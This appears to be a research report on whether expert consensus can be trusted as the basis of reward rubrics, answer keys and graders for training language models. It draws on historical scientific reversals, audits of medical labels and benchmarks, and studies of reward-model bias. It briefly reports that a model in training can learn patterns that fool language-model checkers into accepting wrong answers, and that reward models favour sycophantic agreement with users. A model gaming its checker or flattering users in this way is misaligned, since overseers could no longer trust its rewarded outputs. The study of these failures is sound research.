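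Most researchers had apparently made the mistake of abandoning bacterial theories of ulcers before the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published his 1954 study. Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria, but his method was unsuited to detecting them. In a popular version of the story, bacterial theories flourished until then. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four named bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid.

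Experts had some reason to doubt that bacteria cause ulcers. Early in the twentieth century the American researcher Edward Rosenow blamed ulcers on streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, and advised surgeons to remove the sources of infection. Other researchers could not reproduce his results. Rosenow was right that bacteria cause ulcers but wrong about which bacteria, where they live and how to treat them. A reward given only for saying "bacteria cause ulcers" would have favoured his answer, including the surgery, which did not help.

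### Quasicrystals

Textbooks in 1982 defined a crystal as a solid whose atoms form a regularly repeating pattern. Such a pattern can look the same after a half, third, quarter or sixth of a turn, but mathematicians had proved that it cannot after a fifth or a tenth. In April that year, Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working at the US National Bureau of Standards, passed electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons produced sharp spots with tenfold symmetry, which seemed impossible.

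Most crystallographers would have suspected twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at different angles and appear to have a forbidden symmetry. Shechtman looked for twins within small regions of the sample and found none. His group leader asked him to leave, and a journal rejected an early version of his paper. The paper appeared in November 1984, with Ilan Blech, Denis Gratias and John Cahn as co-authors.

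The mathematical proof was correct, but the experts wrongly assumed that only a repeating pattern could produce sharp spots. Within weeks of the paper, Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory of "quasicrystals", solids whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never exactly repeats. It explained the spots better than Shechtman and Blech's first model, which joined clusters of atoms largely at random. So Shechtman was right about the observation, but his first account of the structure was incomplete.

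Other laboratories soon reproduced the spots. By 1987 researchers had grown samples large enough to examine with X-rays, which answered a common objection to relying on electron diffraction. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography published a new definition of a crystal that does not require repetition, and Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011. The change took about ten years, or five if we count only to the X-ray evidence. It was quick partly because any well-equipped laboratory could make the alloy and examine it.

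### Peanuts in infancy

In 1998 a British government committee advised parents in families with allergies to keep peanuts from their children until age three. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice for high-risk infants in 2000. The reasoning was plausible. An infant's immune system is immature, so early contact with a common allergen might provoke an allergy, and waiting seemed to carry little risk.

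The British allergist Gideon Lack and his colleagues suspected the opposite. In 2003 they linked peanut allergy to skin creams containing peanut oil, which suggested that children might become allergic through damaged skin but develop tolerance by eating peanuts. In 2008 they compared Jewish schoolchildren in Britain, where infants rarely ate peanuts, with those in Israel, where infants often ate peanut snacks. About 1.85% of the British children were allergic, compared with 0.17% of the Israeli children. The two groups had similar ancestry, but the countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison was only suggestive.

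In *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (2015), Du Toit, Lack and colleagues randomly assigned 640 infants with severe eczema, egg allergy or both to eat peanut regularly or avoid it. At age five, 17.2% of the avoidance group and 3.2% of the eating group were allergic to peanut. By 2017, US guidelines recommended introducing peanut early to infants at high risk, after an allergy test.

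The consensus had weakened well before the trial. In 2008 the American academy found too little evidence to support delaying allergenic foods, so it withdrew its advice to avoid peanuts but did not recommend introducing them early. The American advice had lasted eight years, and the trial showed seven years later that it had been harmful.

### What a rubric of the time would have done

Nobody wrote rubrics for language models in 1930 or 1985, but we can ask what leading experts would have put in them.

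Peanut advice is the clearest case of inversion, where the correct answer scores below the wrong one. A rubric from 2001 would probably have given points for telling the parents of a high-risk infant to wait until age three and, because allergic reactions can kill, deducted points for recommending peanut earlier. Suppose the advice to wait earned 8 points, other sound advice earned up to 17, and recommending early peanut lost 10. An otherwise perfect answer would score 25 with the consensus advice, 17 if it left out the timing, and 7 with the correct advice. Developers have good reason to deduct heavily for dangerous advice, but doing so also makes the penalty for a correct answer largest where experts are mistaken about what is dangerous. A rubric from 2010 might have ignored the timing.

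For ulcers in 1985, the penalty would have been smaller. Criteria that called for acid-suppressing drugs would have been correct, and an answer that recommended them while mentioning a possible infection could have lost marks only on the criterion about the cause. An answer that told patients to take antibiotics instead would have scored badly, and somewhat fairly, because researchers had not yet established which antibiotics worked. It would be harder to defend penalizing an answer that described Marshall and Warren's correlation and recommended a trial.

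The quasicrystal case fits an answer key better. A multiple-choice question from 1983 might have asked which symmetry a crystal cannot have, with "fivefold" as the right answer. That key was correct for repeating patterns, and it became wrong for crystals in general only when experts changed the definition. A developer who never revised the key would keep penalizing the answer experts now accept.

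Whether a rubric gave credit to continental drift would have depended on who wrote it. A panel of American geologists in 1930 would have marked Wegener's claim as wrong, but a South African panel might have given it credit because its members had seen more of the relevant rocks. American fossil specialists would have been little help even decades later. In *The Validation of Continental Drift*, Gould recalls only one prominent American in his field who openly supported drift during his student years. Experts were also split over ulcers. Thagard notes that bacteriologists quickly accepted that bacteria lived in the stomach, while many gastroenterologists resisted the idea that they caused ulcers. A developer who recruits the obvious specialists may therefore leave out the experts best placed to judge the evidence.

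### Dissenters who were wrong

The Berkeley virologist Peter Duesberg was a member of the US National Academy of Sciences and an authority on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless, and he later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and the AIDS drug AZT. He also argued that HIV did not meet Koch's postulates, tests from the 1880s for whether a microbe causes a disease. People with haemophilia provided strong evidence against him, because some had caught HIV from contaminated blood products and others had not. Darby and colleagues reported in 1995 that among British men with severe haemophilia, the yearly death rate stayed at about 8 per 1,000 in those without HIV but had reached 81 per 1,000 by 1991–92 in those with it. The success of HIV drugs from 1996 was further evidence against him.

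Duesberg's view did great harm when it gained influence. In 2000 the South African president Thabo Mbeki appointed him to an advisory panel on AIDS, and the government was slow to provide HIV drugs. Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths (*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*).

The argument from Koch's postulates also appeared in the ulcer dispute. In 1995 John Graham, a critic of the NIH panel, objected that nobody had met the postulates for *H. pylori* and ulcers. Thagard replies that meeting them is good evidence of a cause but isn't required, since doctors accept that microbes cause leprosy and typhoid even though the postulates haven't been met for either. The same argument supported a dissenter in one dispute and the old consensus in the other, and it led to the wrong conclusion both times. A grader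 who judged answers by how rigorous they sounded could easily have been misled too.

Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, insisted that quasicrystals were twinned ordinary crystals. In 1985 many crystallographers shared his doubts. They changed their minds as better samples appeared, but he did not, and by his death in 1994 he was almost alone. His claim had become a minority view, but it was no more accurate than when most experts held it. A reward for disagreeing with experts would have favoured Shechtman's claim in 1983 and Pauling's ten years later.

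Correct and incorrect dissenters can also be hard to tell apart at the time. John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, began treating ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics in 1958 and eventually claimed to have treated about 30,000 patients with nearly perfect results. A medical journal rejected his paper, the Greek authorities refused to approve the drug, and a disciplinary committee fined him. He died in 1980, shortly before Marshall and Warren's work made his theory respectable. Science-Based Medicine compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with pancreatic enzymes. Both relied on testimonials, fought regulators and asked for a proper trial. Gonzalez got a trial, and Chabot and colleagues reported in 2010 that patients with pancreatic cancer who chose his treatment lived a median of 4.3 months, compared with 14 months for those who chose chemotherapy.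 The patients were not randomized, but the difference was large. Lykoudis never identified the bacteria and kept no systematic record of outcomes, so a doctor in 1965 had little reason to expect his treatment to do better in a trial.

Lists of vindicated dissenters are a poor guide to how often dissenters are right, because wrong ideas that never catch on leave few records. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 scientists dissent from a consensus and 30 of them are correct. Historians write about 20 of the 30 because their ideas changed a field, and about 20 of the other 970 because they were famous or did unusual harm. Half of the dissenters in the history books would then have been right, compared with only 3% of all dissenters.

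Radomski and colleagues think scientists have quite rarely rejected a better theory prematurely. Their most prominent examples are continental drift, the bacterial cause of ulcers and Mendel's genetics. More often, they argue, scientists stay divided until the evidence improves. That is encouraging, but it applies to broad theories rather than to the thousands of narrower claims that a medical rubric might contain. The record also omits correct ideas that nobody has revived, and Lykoudis's ideas about ulcers might have been among them if Marshall and Warren had given up in 1983.

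### How often trials overturn medical practice

Medicine offers something closer to a base rate, because researchers sometimes test practices that doctors already use. A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an older or lesser alternative. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered 3,017 trials from 2003 to 2017, of which 1,644 tested established practices and the rest tested new ones. It found 396 reversals, about 24% of the trials of established practices. The table compares this with an earlier review of one leading journal, *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), and a review of three cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021).

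| Review | Tests of any practice | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share of established-practice tests | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 1,344 | 363 (27%) | 146 | 40% | 11% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 3,017 | 1,644 (54%) | 396 | 24% | 13% |
| Haslam and colleagues | 1,542 | 495 (32%) | 64 | 13% | 4% |

The figure dropped from 40% to 24% between the first two reviews mainly because the later one classified twice as large a share of its trials as tests of established practice. As a share of all tests, reversals were about equally common in both reviews, so the drop does not show that medicine became more reliable. The first review also included articles other than randomized trials. The figure therefore depends heavily on what reviewers count as established. Herrera-Perez and colleagues used a broad definition that included practices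 in only occasional use, if guidelines endorsed them or there was evidence of use outside trials.

Some reversals closely match the situation in this report. National stroke guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who did not, and the stockings increased complications. A rubric based on those guidelines would have rewarded useless and sometimes harmful advice. Professional colleges in the United States and Britain supported immediate delivery for women whose waters broke a few weeks early, but a trial found that waiting did not significantly increase infections in newborns and led to fewer breathing problems.

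Other entries are weaker evidence of expert error. One trial found that nicotine patches did not significantly help pregnant women stop smoking. A later Cochrane review of several trials estimated that nicotine replacement improved quit rates by about 40%, with doubts about the trials that lacked a placebo. Another trial compared yearly mammograms from about age 40 with usual care. The death rate from breast cancer was 17% lower with screening, but the uncertainty range ran from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase, and the reviewers counted the result as a reversal. In 2020 Duffy and colleagues reported a clear reduction in deaths over the first ten years of the same trial, and in 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening every two years from age 40. A trial may fail to show a benefit only because the researchers enrolled too few people to detect it. Systematic reviews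 confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals, and those 209 make up about 13% of the tests of established practice. For most of the rest, a review was inconclusive or nobody had done one.

Even a perfect count would not give the share of all practices that are wrong, because researchers choose what to test. They rarely run trials of practices with obvious benefits, such as insulin for type 1 diabetes. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 do not work. If researchers test 40 of the 100 failures but only 120 of the 900 successes, a quarter of the tests will be reversals, although only a tenth of the practices are wrong. Leading journals may also favour surprising results. But a count can also understate the share of wrong practices. Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of negative trials go unreported, and many practices that don't work may never be tested.

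A reversal also doesn't show that a particular dissenter was right. The reviews did not poll doctors, so we don't know how many believed in each practice. Haslam and colleagues could not measure how strongly experts had recommended the practices they studied, and some of the reversed practices, such as using wearable devices for weight loss, were never settled medical opinion. Any dissenters may have wanted a different treatment that was also useless. For example, the trial of stockings supported people who doubted that stockings worked, but not anyone who proposed a herbal remedy instead.

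These reviews do establish that guidelines and common practice contain errors often enough to matter, and that the errors can last. Haslam and colleagues found that cancer practices had been in use for a median of at least nine years (range 1 to 50) before the trial that reversed them. A rubric written during those years would probably have included the mistake.

### The case for deference, and a reply

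Although expert consensus is sometimes wrong, a judge whose only evidence on a question is what the experts say does best to back the consensus whenever it is more likely to be right than any single alternative. The consensus can be wrong fairly often and still meet that condition, because there are usually several ways to disagree with it.

For example, suppose 100 questions each have one consensus answer and three dissenting ones. The consensus is right on 80 questions, and one of the dissenting answers is right on each of the other 20. Only 20 of the 300 dissenting answers, or about 7%, are then correct, so a bonus for dissent would reward 14 wrong answers for every correct one. Even if the consensus were wrong on 40 questions, only 13% of the dissenting answers would be correct. Training a model on such a bonus would mostly teach it to repeat mistaken dissenters like Duesberg.

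The argument applies only to a judge with no independent evidence, which excludes someone who has read the decisive trial or checked a proof. For instance, an AI system that disproved the unit distance conjecture in 2026 had no reason to defer to the mathematicians who expected it to be true. The argument also assumes that the judge has consulted the right experts, and it was far from obvious who those were for continental drift and ulcers.

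Deferring to experts justifies giving the dissenting view a low probability, but not zero. Suppose a doctor in 1983 thought there was a 5% chance that bacteria caused most ulcers. A finding ten times as likely if the theory was true as if it was false would have raised that to about 34%, and a second, independent finding of the same strength to about 84%. A doctor who started at zero would have stayed there whatever the evidence. Similarly, if training has made a model almost never produce the correct answer, that answer has little chance of being rewarded even after experts revise the rubric.

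A small chance that a treatment works can also justify testing it, even when it doesn't justify using it. In 1967 Lykoudis asked the Greek health minister for a trial with 100 patients, half on his drug and half on the standard treatment. He accepted that officials might reasonably refuse to approve the drug, but he thought they should still test it. His chance of being right may have looked small, but the trial would have cost little compared with the benefit of a cure for a disease that affects up to a tenth of the population.

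Low probabilities differ greatly, so a model can give every dissenting view some probability and still leave the remote ones out of its advice. By the late 1990s the chance that HIV was harmless was too small to mention to a patient, but by 1988 the chance that bacteria caused ulcers was large enough to affect treatment. A grader could not have told these cases apart just by counting the experts on each side.

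## Expert labels and answer keys checked against a better standard

New measurements and trials settled the disputes in the previous section, sometimes after decades. When experts have already labelled a set of cases, researchers can check their judgments more quickly by finding a more reliable answer for each case and counting how often the labels were wrong. These labels are also closer to the ones that developers turn into rewards. However, the more reliable answer may come from a longer discussion, a patient's own report or a published paper, and any of these can be wrong too.

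### Eye images graded alone and then discussed

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade the damage from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs independently, then discussed every image on which they differed until they agreed on a grade.

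Measured against the final grades, each specialist working alone caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that were moderate or worse. A majority vote of the three caught 88.1%, missing about one case in eight. Each specialist correctly cleared 99% of the images below that threshold.

The missed 11.9% is an upper limit on how often a correct minority lost the vote in these cases. The specialists initially disagreed on every corrected image, but the final grade was not always one of their first grades. For example, if the first grades were none, mild and mild, and the discussion ended at moderate, all three specialists had been wrong. Some corrections also reflect a change in definitions. The specialists found that the official definitions left grey areas, such as how to grade an image with many small haemorrhages, and agreed on more precise ones as they went along.

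If three graders with these detection rates made independent errors, their majority would catch 87% to 89% of cases. The actual figure falls within that range, so it gives no sign that the graders shared many mistakes. But the study could hardly have detected shared mistakes, because its standard was itself the graders' consensus. When all three gave an image the same wrong grade, nobody discussed it and the wrong grade became the standard. When they did discuss an image, a persuasive specialist could also have talked the other two out of a correct grade.

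Three general ophthalmologists graded the same images, and their majority differed from the specialists' final grade on 193 of them. A retina specialist reviewed the reasons. The most common, at 36%, was that the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessels. Another 20% involved artifacts such as dust on the lens. The specialists had also disagreed about artifacts, and the same dust spot could cause correlated errors by misleading graders on many images.

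The choice of standard also affected how well an AI system appeared to perform. Krause and colleagues trained a neural network to detect the disease and tested it with images of increasing resolution. They measured the probability that the network would rank a random diseased image above a random healthy one. For mild or worse disease, higher resolution improved this figure by less than 1% when the standard was the specialists' majority vote. When the standard was the grades the specialists reached through discussion, the figure rose from 0.952 to 0.984. This is probably because sharper images reveal lesions that graders overlook, and a correct detection counts as a false alarm if the majority label is "healthy". A developer who relied on majority labels would have had little reason to prefer the higher-resolution system.

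### Patients' pain and survival as the standard

Researchers can also check expert labels against a standard from outside the profession. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a 2021 study in which Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays alone. Radiologists usually grade such X-rays for arthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations.

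On a 100-point scale, Black patients in the study reported pain 10.6 points worse than other patients did. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The grades alone would suggest that most of the gap came from causes outside the knee, such as stress. These results come from 11,320 X-rays of 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not used to train the network. A network trained without any Black patients explained about 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grades did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much on average.

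The study suggests that the radiologists' scale misses something visible in the image. It does not show that a dissenting radiologist was right, because the radiologists may have applied the scale correctly. Grades from more radiologists using the same scale would not have revealed the omission, and a reward based on those grades would have penalized a model for reporting what the scale leaves out.

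The network's score accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it used. Grote and Keeling object that the researchers assume the extra pain arises in the knee without giving a causal explanation. Patients' reports are also an imperfect standard. Berger and Baria (2022), in *Assessing Pain Research*, note that many people call these reports the gold standard, although memory, incentives and culture all affect them. If groups describe the same pain differently, a network might learn to recognize the group instead of the injury. Pierson and colleagues found that the score still predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades within racial and income groups, which makes this explanation less likely.

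Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) checked models trained on expert labels against survival, which is much harder to dispute than pain. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, they had 11 intensive-care consultants label 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). They trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and another on the majority labels, then tested the models on 2,600 records from a different dataset. A counted as correct for the half from patients who left intensive care alive within the hour, and E for the half from patients who died within the hour.

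The model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 out of 1. A model trained on the majority vote of only the most consistent consultants, whose labels a model could reproduce well, scored 0.438. This gap is weaker evidence against counting every expert equally than it appears, because a model that labelled every patient A would have been right half the time. The consultants had also rated how ill patients were, not whether they would die within the hour, and the test marked every middle grade as wrong. With several hours of readings per patient and more lenient cut-offs, the selective vote did only slightly better than the full vote. The study's main strength is its standard, which no consultant's opinion could influence, but we can't learn much about majority votes from 60 training records.

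### Audits of answer keys

If an answer key is wrong, a correct answer can be marked wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, and the expert who contributed each question also supplied its answer. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used human reviewers and AI to audit the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that published research directly conflicted with about 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points).

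One question was how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after it is punctured in a sterile environment. The answer key gave one hour. FutureHouse read the US standard as applying that limit to vials but not to ampoules, which should be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found a presentation slide that could mislead a reader into giving the one-hour answer, and noted that AI research tools often make this mistake.

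The benchmark's creators reply in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026). They recruited students from leading US universities to solve samples of 200 questions, and passed any objections between organizers, question authors and auditors until everyone agreed. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found about 18%. That figure would have been 25% if one reviewer's objection had been enough to flag a question, so much of the gap between the two audits may come from how they treated lone objections.

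In several cases, one reviewer knew of decisive evidence that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, and it confirmed the answer in the key. A simple vote could have overruled that reviewer, whereas a discussion gave the others a chance to examine the evidence. Phan and colleagues also note that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which are hard to check in the literature. An audit that treats published papers as the standard could count a correct but unpublished finding as an error.

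The benchmark's selection process probably increased the share of wrong answer keys. Its creators accepted only questions for which leading models' answers didn't match the key. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed this test and went to human reviewers. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key, and nearly all of those passed because the models gave either the right answer or a different wrong one, then about 16% of the questions sent to reviewers would have had wrong keys. The reviewers were not expected to check every solution in full, so many of these errors could have survived.

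The same filter tended to remove widely shared errors. If a key repeated a false belief that the models had also learned, their answers would have matched the key and the filter would have removed the question. The audits therefore provide little evidence of how often a consensus answer is wrong. Most of the errors they found are probably slips or misreadings by individual contributors.

A wrong answer key based on consensus can do more damage in training than one with an idiosyncratic error. If none of the model's answers to a question matches the wrong key, they all score zero and group-relative training makes no change. Training penalizes correct answers only if another answer to the question makes the same mistake as the key. That is unlikely when the key contains one person's arithmetic slip, but quite likely when it repeats an error found in many textbooks.

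In *HLE-Verified*, a larger audit covering the whole benchmark, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 668 of the 2,500 questions correct as released, revised another 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Many of the 19 kinds of defect they looked for concern the wording or the accompanying explanation, so these totals do not mean that most of the answer keys were wrong. They also tested eight leading models, whose average accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or key had been wrong.

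Those larger gains suggest that the original benchmark often marked good answers wrong, but they overstate the effect somewhat. Clarifying a confusing question can help a model that had answered it wrong. The auditors also used answers from leading models to find suspicious questions, although experts made the final decisions. If the experts changed a correct key to match a mistake the models shared, the models' scores would have risen too.

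MMLU, an older and widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, also contains errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked 100 questions from each subject and released the results as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error, but in virology, 57% of the questions they checked did. These figures include unclear questions and questions with more than one right answer, so the share of wrong answer keys is lower.

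### Correct answers that automatic checkers reject

Even when an answer key is right, the program that compares answers with it can make mistakes. Many developers train models on mathematics problems with a checker that follows fixed rules. If the key lists 0.5 and the model writes "one half", a simple checker may give no reward, an error researchers call a false negative.

*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang et al., 2025) found that rule-based checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average across several mathematics datasets. *TinyV* (Xu et al., 2025) used language models to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected on one large training set, and judged more than 38% of them to be correct. The 14% is a share of all correct answers, while the 38% is a share of rejected answers, which can be high even if the checker rejects few correct ones.

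These errors usually penalize an unusual format rather than an unusual view. They also do less harm than a false consensus, because the checker rejects a correct answer without rewarding a particular wrong one. But group-relative training can push the model away from a correct answer in unusual notation as strongly as if it were wrong. Xu and colleagues found that adding a small language model to catch false negatives made training faster and improved the final results. However, Huang and colleagues found that a model in training can learn to produce patterns that fool language-model checkers into accepting wrong answers.

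A more capable grader does not help when the answer key is wrong. In Humanity's Last Exam, a language model grades each answer under instructions not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the one in the key. This keeps the grading consistent, but it also means the grader should reject a correct answer when the key is wrong, even if it could have recognized the mistake.

### How often physicians disagree

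A split between experts shows that a question is in dispute, even when nobody knows who is right. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of the HealthBench physicians' verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion that these verdicts covered. Because 94.1% of the combinations were each judged by exactly two physicians, most splits had no majority on which to base a reward.

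Borgohain and Mariathas then examined why the physicians' verdicts varied. Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes real differences in quality between answers, so it is not a measure of disagreement. If two physicians both pass a good answer and both fail a bad one, their verdicts vary even though they agree completely. The published figures imply that somewhat more than a quarter of the 81.8% comes from differences between cases, and the rest from physicians who gave different verdicts on the same case.

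Removing unusually strict or lenient physicians would do little to reduce the splits. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but on only 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Where medical knowledge itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, almost the same rate as where nothing was uncertain. Agreement between physicians is therefore a poor sign that a medical question is settled, though they may have agreed that an answer should admit the uncertainty.

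Some dissenting votes may not reflect a stable view. No physician judged the same case twice, so the study cannot separate lasting differences of opinion from chance variation. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with one type of borderline finding repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians judging AI answers are similarly inconsistent, many splits would come from doctors who might have voted differently on another day. Such splits make labels noisier but do not show that a minority of physicians holds a correct view.

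### Novel work in peer review

Scientific journals and funding agencies also use expert judgement to decide what to reward. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler et al., 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Of the 808 that were eventually published, the 14 most-cited had all been rejected by those three journals. Yet the reviewers' judgement had some value, because papers with lower review scores received fewer citations on average.

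The 14 rejections are less surprising than they seem, because these journals reject nearly all submissions. If they had accepted 8% of the 808 papers at random, they would still have rejected all of the top 14 about 31% of the time. Editors also rejected 12 of the 14 without sending them to reviewers, so those decisions are weak evidence of consensus among reviewers. Citations measure influence, which a paper can have without being correct.

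In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned proposals to expert evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Random assignment makes it unlikely that this happened only because harsher evaluators received the more novel work. The result resembles the orthodoxy discount described earlier, but it would show such a discount only if the novel proposals were as good as the others. The study did not establish how good each proposal was, and unusual projects may fail more often.

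### Raters who are rewarded for agreeing

The studies so far treat experts' labels as sincere, but raters may hide their views if they could lose pay or status for disagreeing. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers write notes about misleading posts and rate each other's notes. In September 2022, X began scoring raters by how often they agreed with a note's final status. New contributors had to reach a minimum score before they could write notes.

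Alimohammadi and colleagues used X's published algorithm to estimate each rater's general viewpoint from past ratings. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% before the change to 36.2% after it, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between their estimated agreement with a note's viewpoint and the rating they gave it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to the share among other raters.

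These patterns fit a simple model in which raters report a weighted average of their private opinion and the result they expect. As the penalty for disagreeing grows, the expected result gets more weight. But the evidence is observational, and X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. People who were active before the change shifted more than newcomers did, which supports the conformity explanation but does not prove it. The minority here is also a group with a shared viewpoint, and the study does not establish whether its ratings were more accurate.

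A developer who pays or keeps raters based on how often they agree with the majority would create a similar incentive. Suppose 30% of raters believe the correct answer is better, but a third of them vote with the majority to protect their standing. The recorded share falls to 20%, and the Bradley-Terry reward gap widens from −0.85 to −1.39. Soft labels would not correct this, because they would record the insincere votes too.

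Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable after the algorithm accounts for their viewpoint and usual generosity. Raters could then consistently disagree with the majority without losing influence. In a test on later data, this reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by about 28% and the average error by about 6%. But a rater who makes the same factual mistake every week is also predictable, so the method protects consistent dissent whether or not it is correct.

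## Tests of reward models and AI judges on unfamiliar or disputed answers

Reward models and AI judges learn from far more text than the experts' labels, so they might recognize a correct answer that most experts reject, or they might favour the familiar mistake even more strongly than the experts do. Researchers could test this by having a model score both answers and comparing the scores.

### What a direct test would need

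A direct test would use questions that most experts got wrong before evidence settled them. For each question, researchers would write a correct answer that contradicts the majority view and a wrong answer that repeats it. They would then measure how often a reward model scores the wrong answer higher.

The two answers should differ only in what they claim, because many other things can affect a score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. An older one favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, could prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. All five scored text slightly higher or lower depending on how closely it resembled the style of particular language models. So the same author should write both answers, at the same length and with the same confidence, since reward models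 also tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt.

The test would also need control questions, on which the majority is right and the dissenting answer is wrong. Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer higher in 90% of the control pairs but in only 50% of the test pairs. The difference of 40 percentage points would estimate how much the model's accuracy falls when the correct answer contradicts the consensus. A model that scores the correct answer higher in 60% of the pairs in both sets is a weak judge, but its results give no evidence that it penalizes dissent. A further set of pairs, in which both answers are correct but one is less familiar, would measure the orthodoxy discount.

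Old disputes make poor test questions for current reward models. In 2001, the standard advice was to delay introducing peanut into children's diets, but a recent model was trained on text about the trial that overturned this advice, so early introduction is now the familiar answer. Researchers would need a reward model trained only on text from before the reversal, or a reversal too recent to appear in the training text. They could then score the correct answer with and without the new evidence to see whether including it removes any penalty.

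A short search of the literature found no published test of reward models or AI judges on unfamiliar or disputed answers, though one may exist. The closest available material is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions written to catch common misconceptions. The best model of the time answered 58% of them truthfully, and the largest models generally did worst, but these results are for models answering questions, not reward models scoring answers. Humans answered 94% truthfully, so few of the correct answers are likely to be minority positions among experts. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that some of the answer keys are wrong or outdated, so the answers need rechecking before reuse.

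*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) took about 75 misconceptions from that set and about 50 from a podcast, then used GPT-4 to generate more, such as the belief that the Earth's magnetic field never reverses. Fein and colleagues cite this work as showing that reward models often score an answer that agrees with the user above a correct one. As in Shapira and colleagues' experiment, the user states the false belief, so a wrong answer may score higher only because it agrees with the user. Removing the user's statement and matching the answers for style would fairly test whether reward models favor popular misconceptions, but not whether they favor expert ones.

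A good result on prepared pairs would still leave some doubt about training, because a model in training produces answers the researchers did not prepare. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized length while training a small model. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions.

### True answers that AI judges reject

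Yue and Vance (2026, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*) come closest to measuring a penalty on true answers. They used small AI judges to reward short factual answers without an answer key. Each judge saw a question and an answer, and gave a probability that the answer was correct. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so a correct answer that the judge rejected earned less than "I don't know".

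The judges were less likely to accept correct answers about countries that no longer exist. At the strictest setting, they accepted 54% to 92% of correct answers about the capitals of present-day countries, but only 13% to 45% of correct answers about the capitals of former countries. They also rejected 62% of the correct and confident answers to questions about which country something is in.

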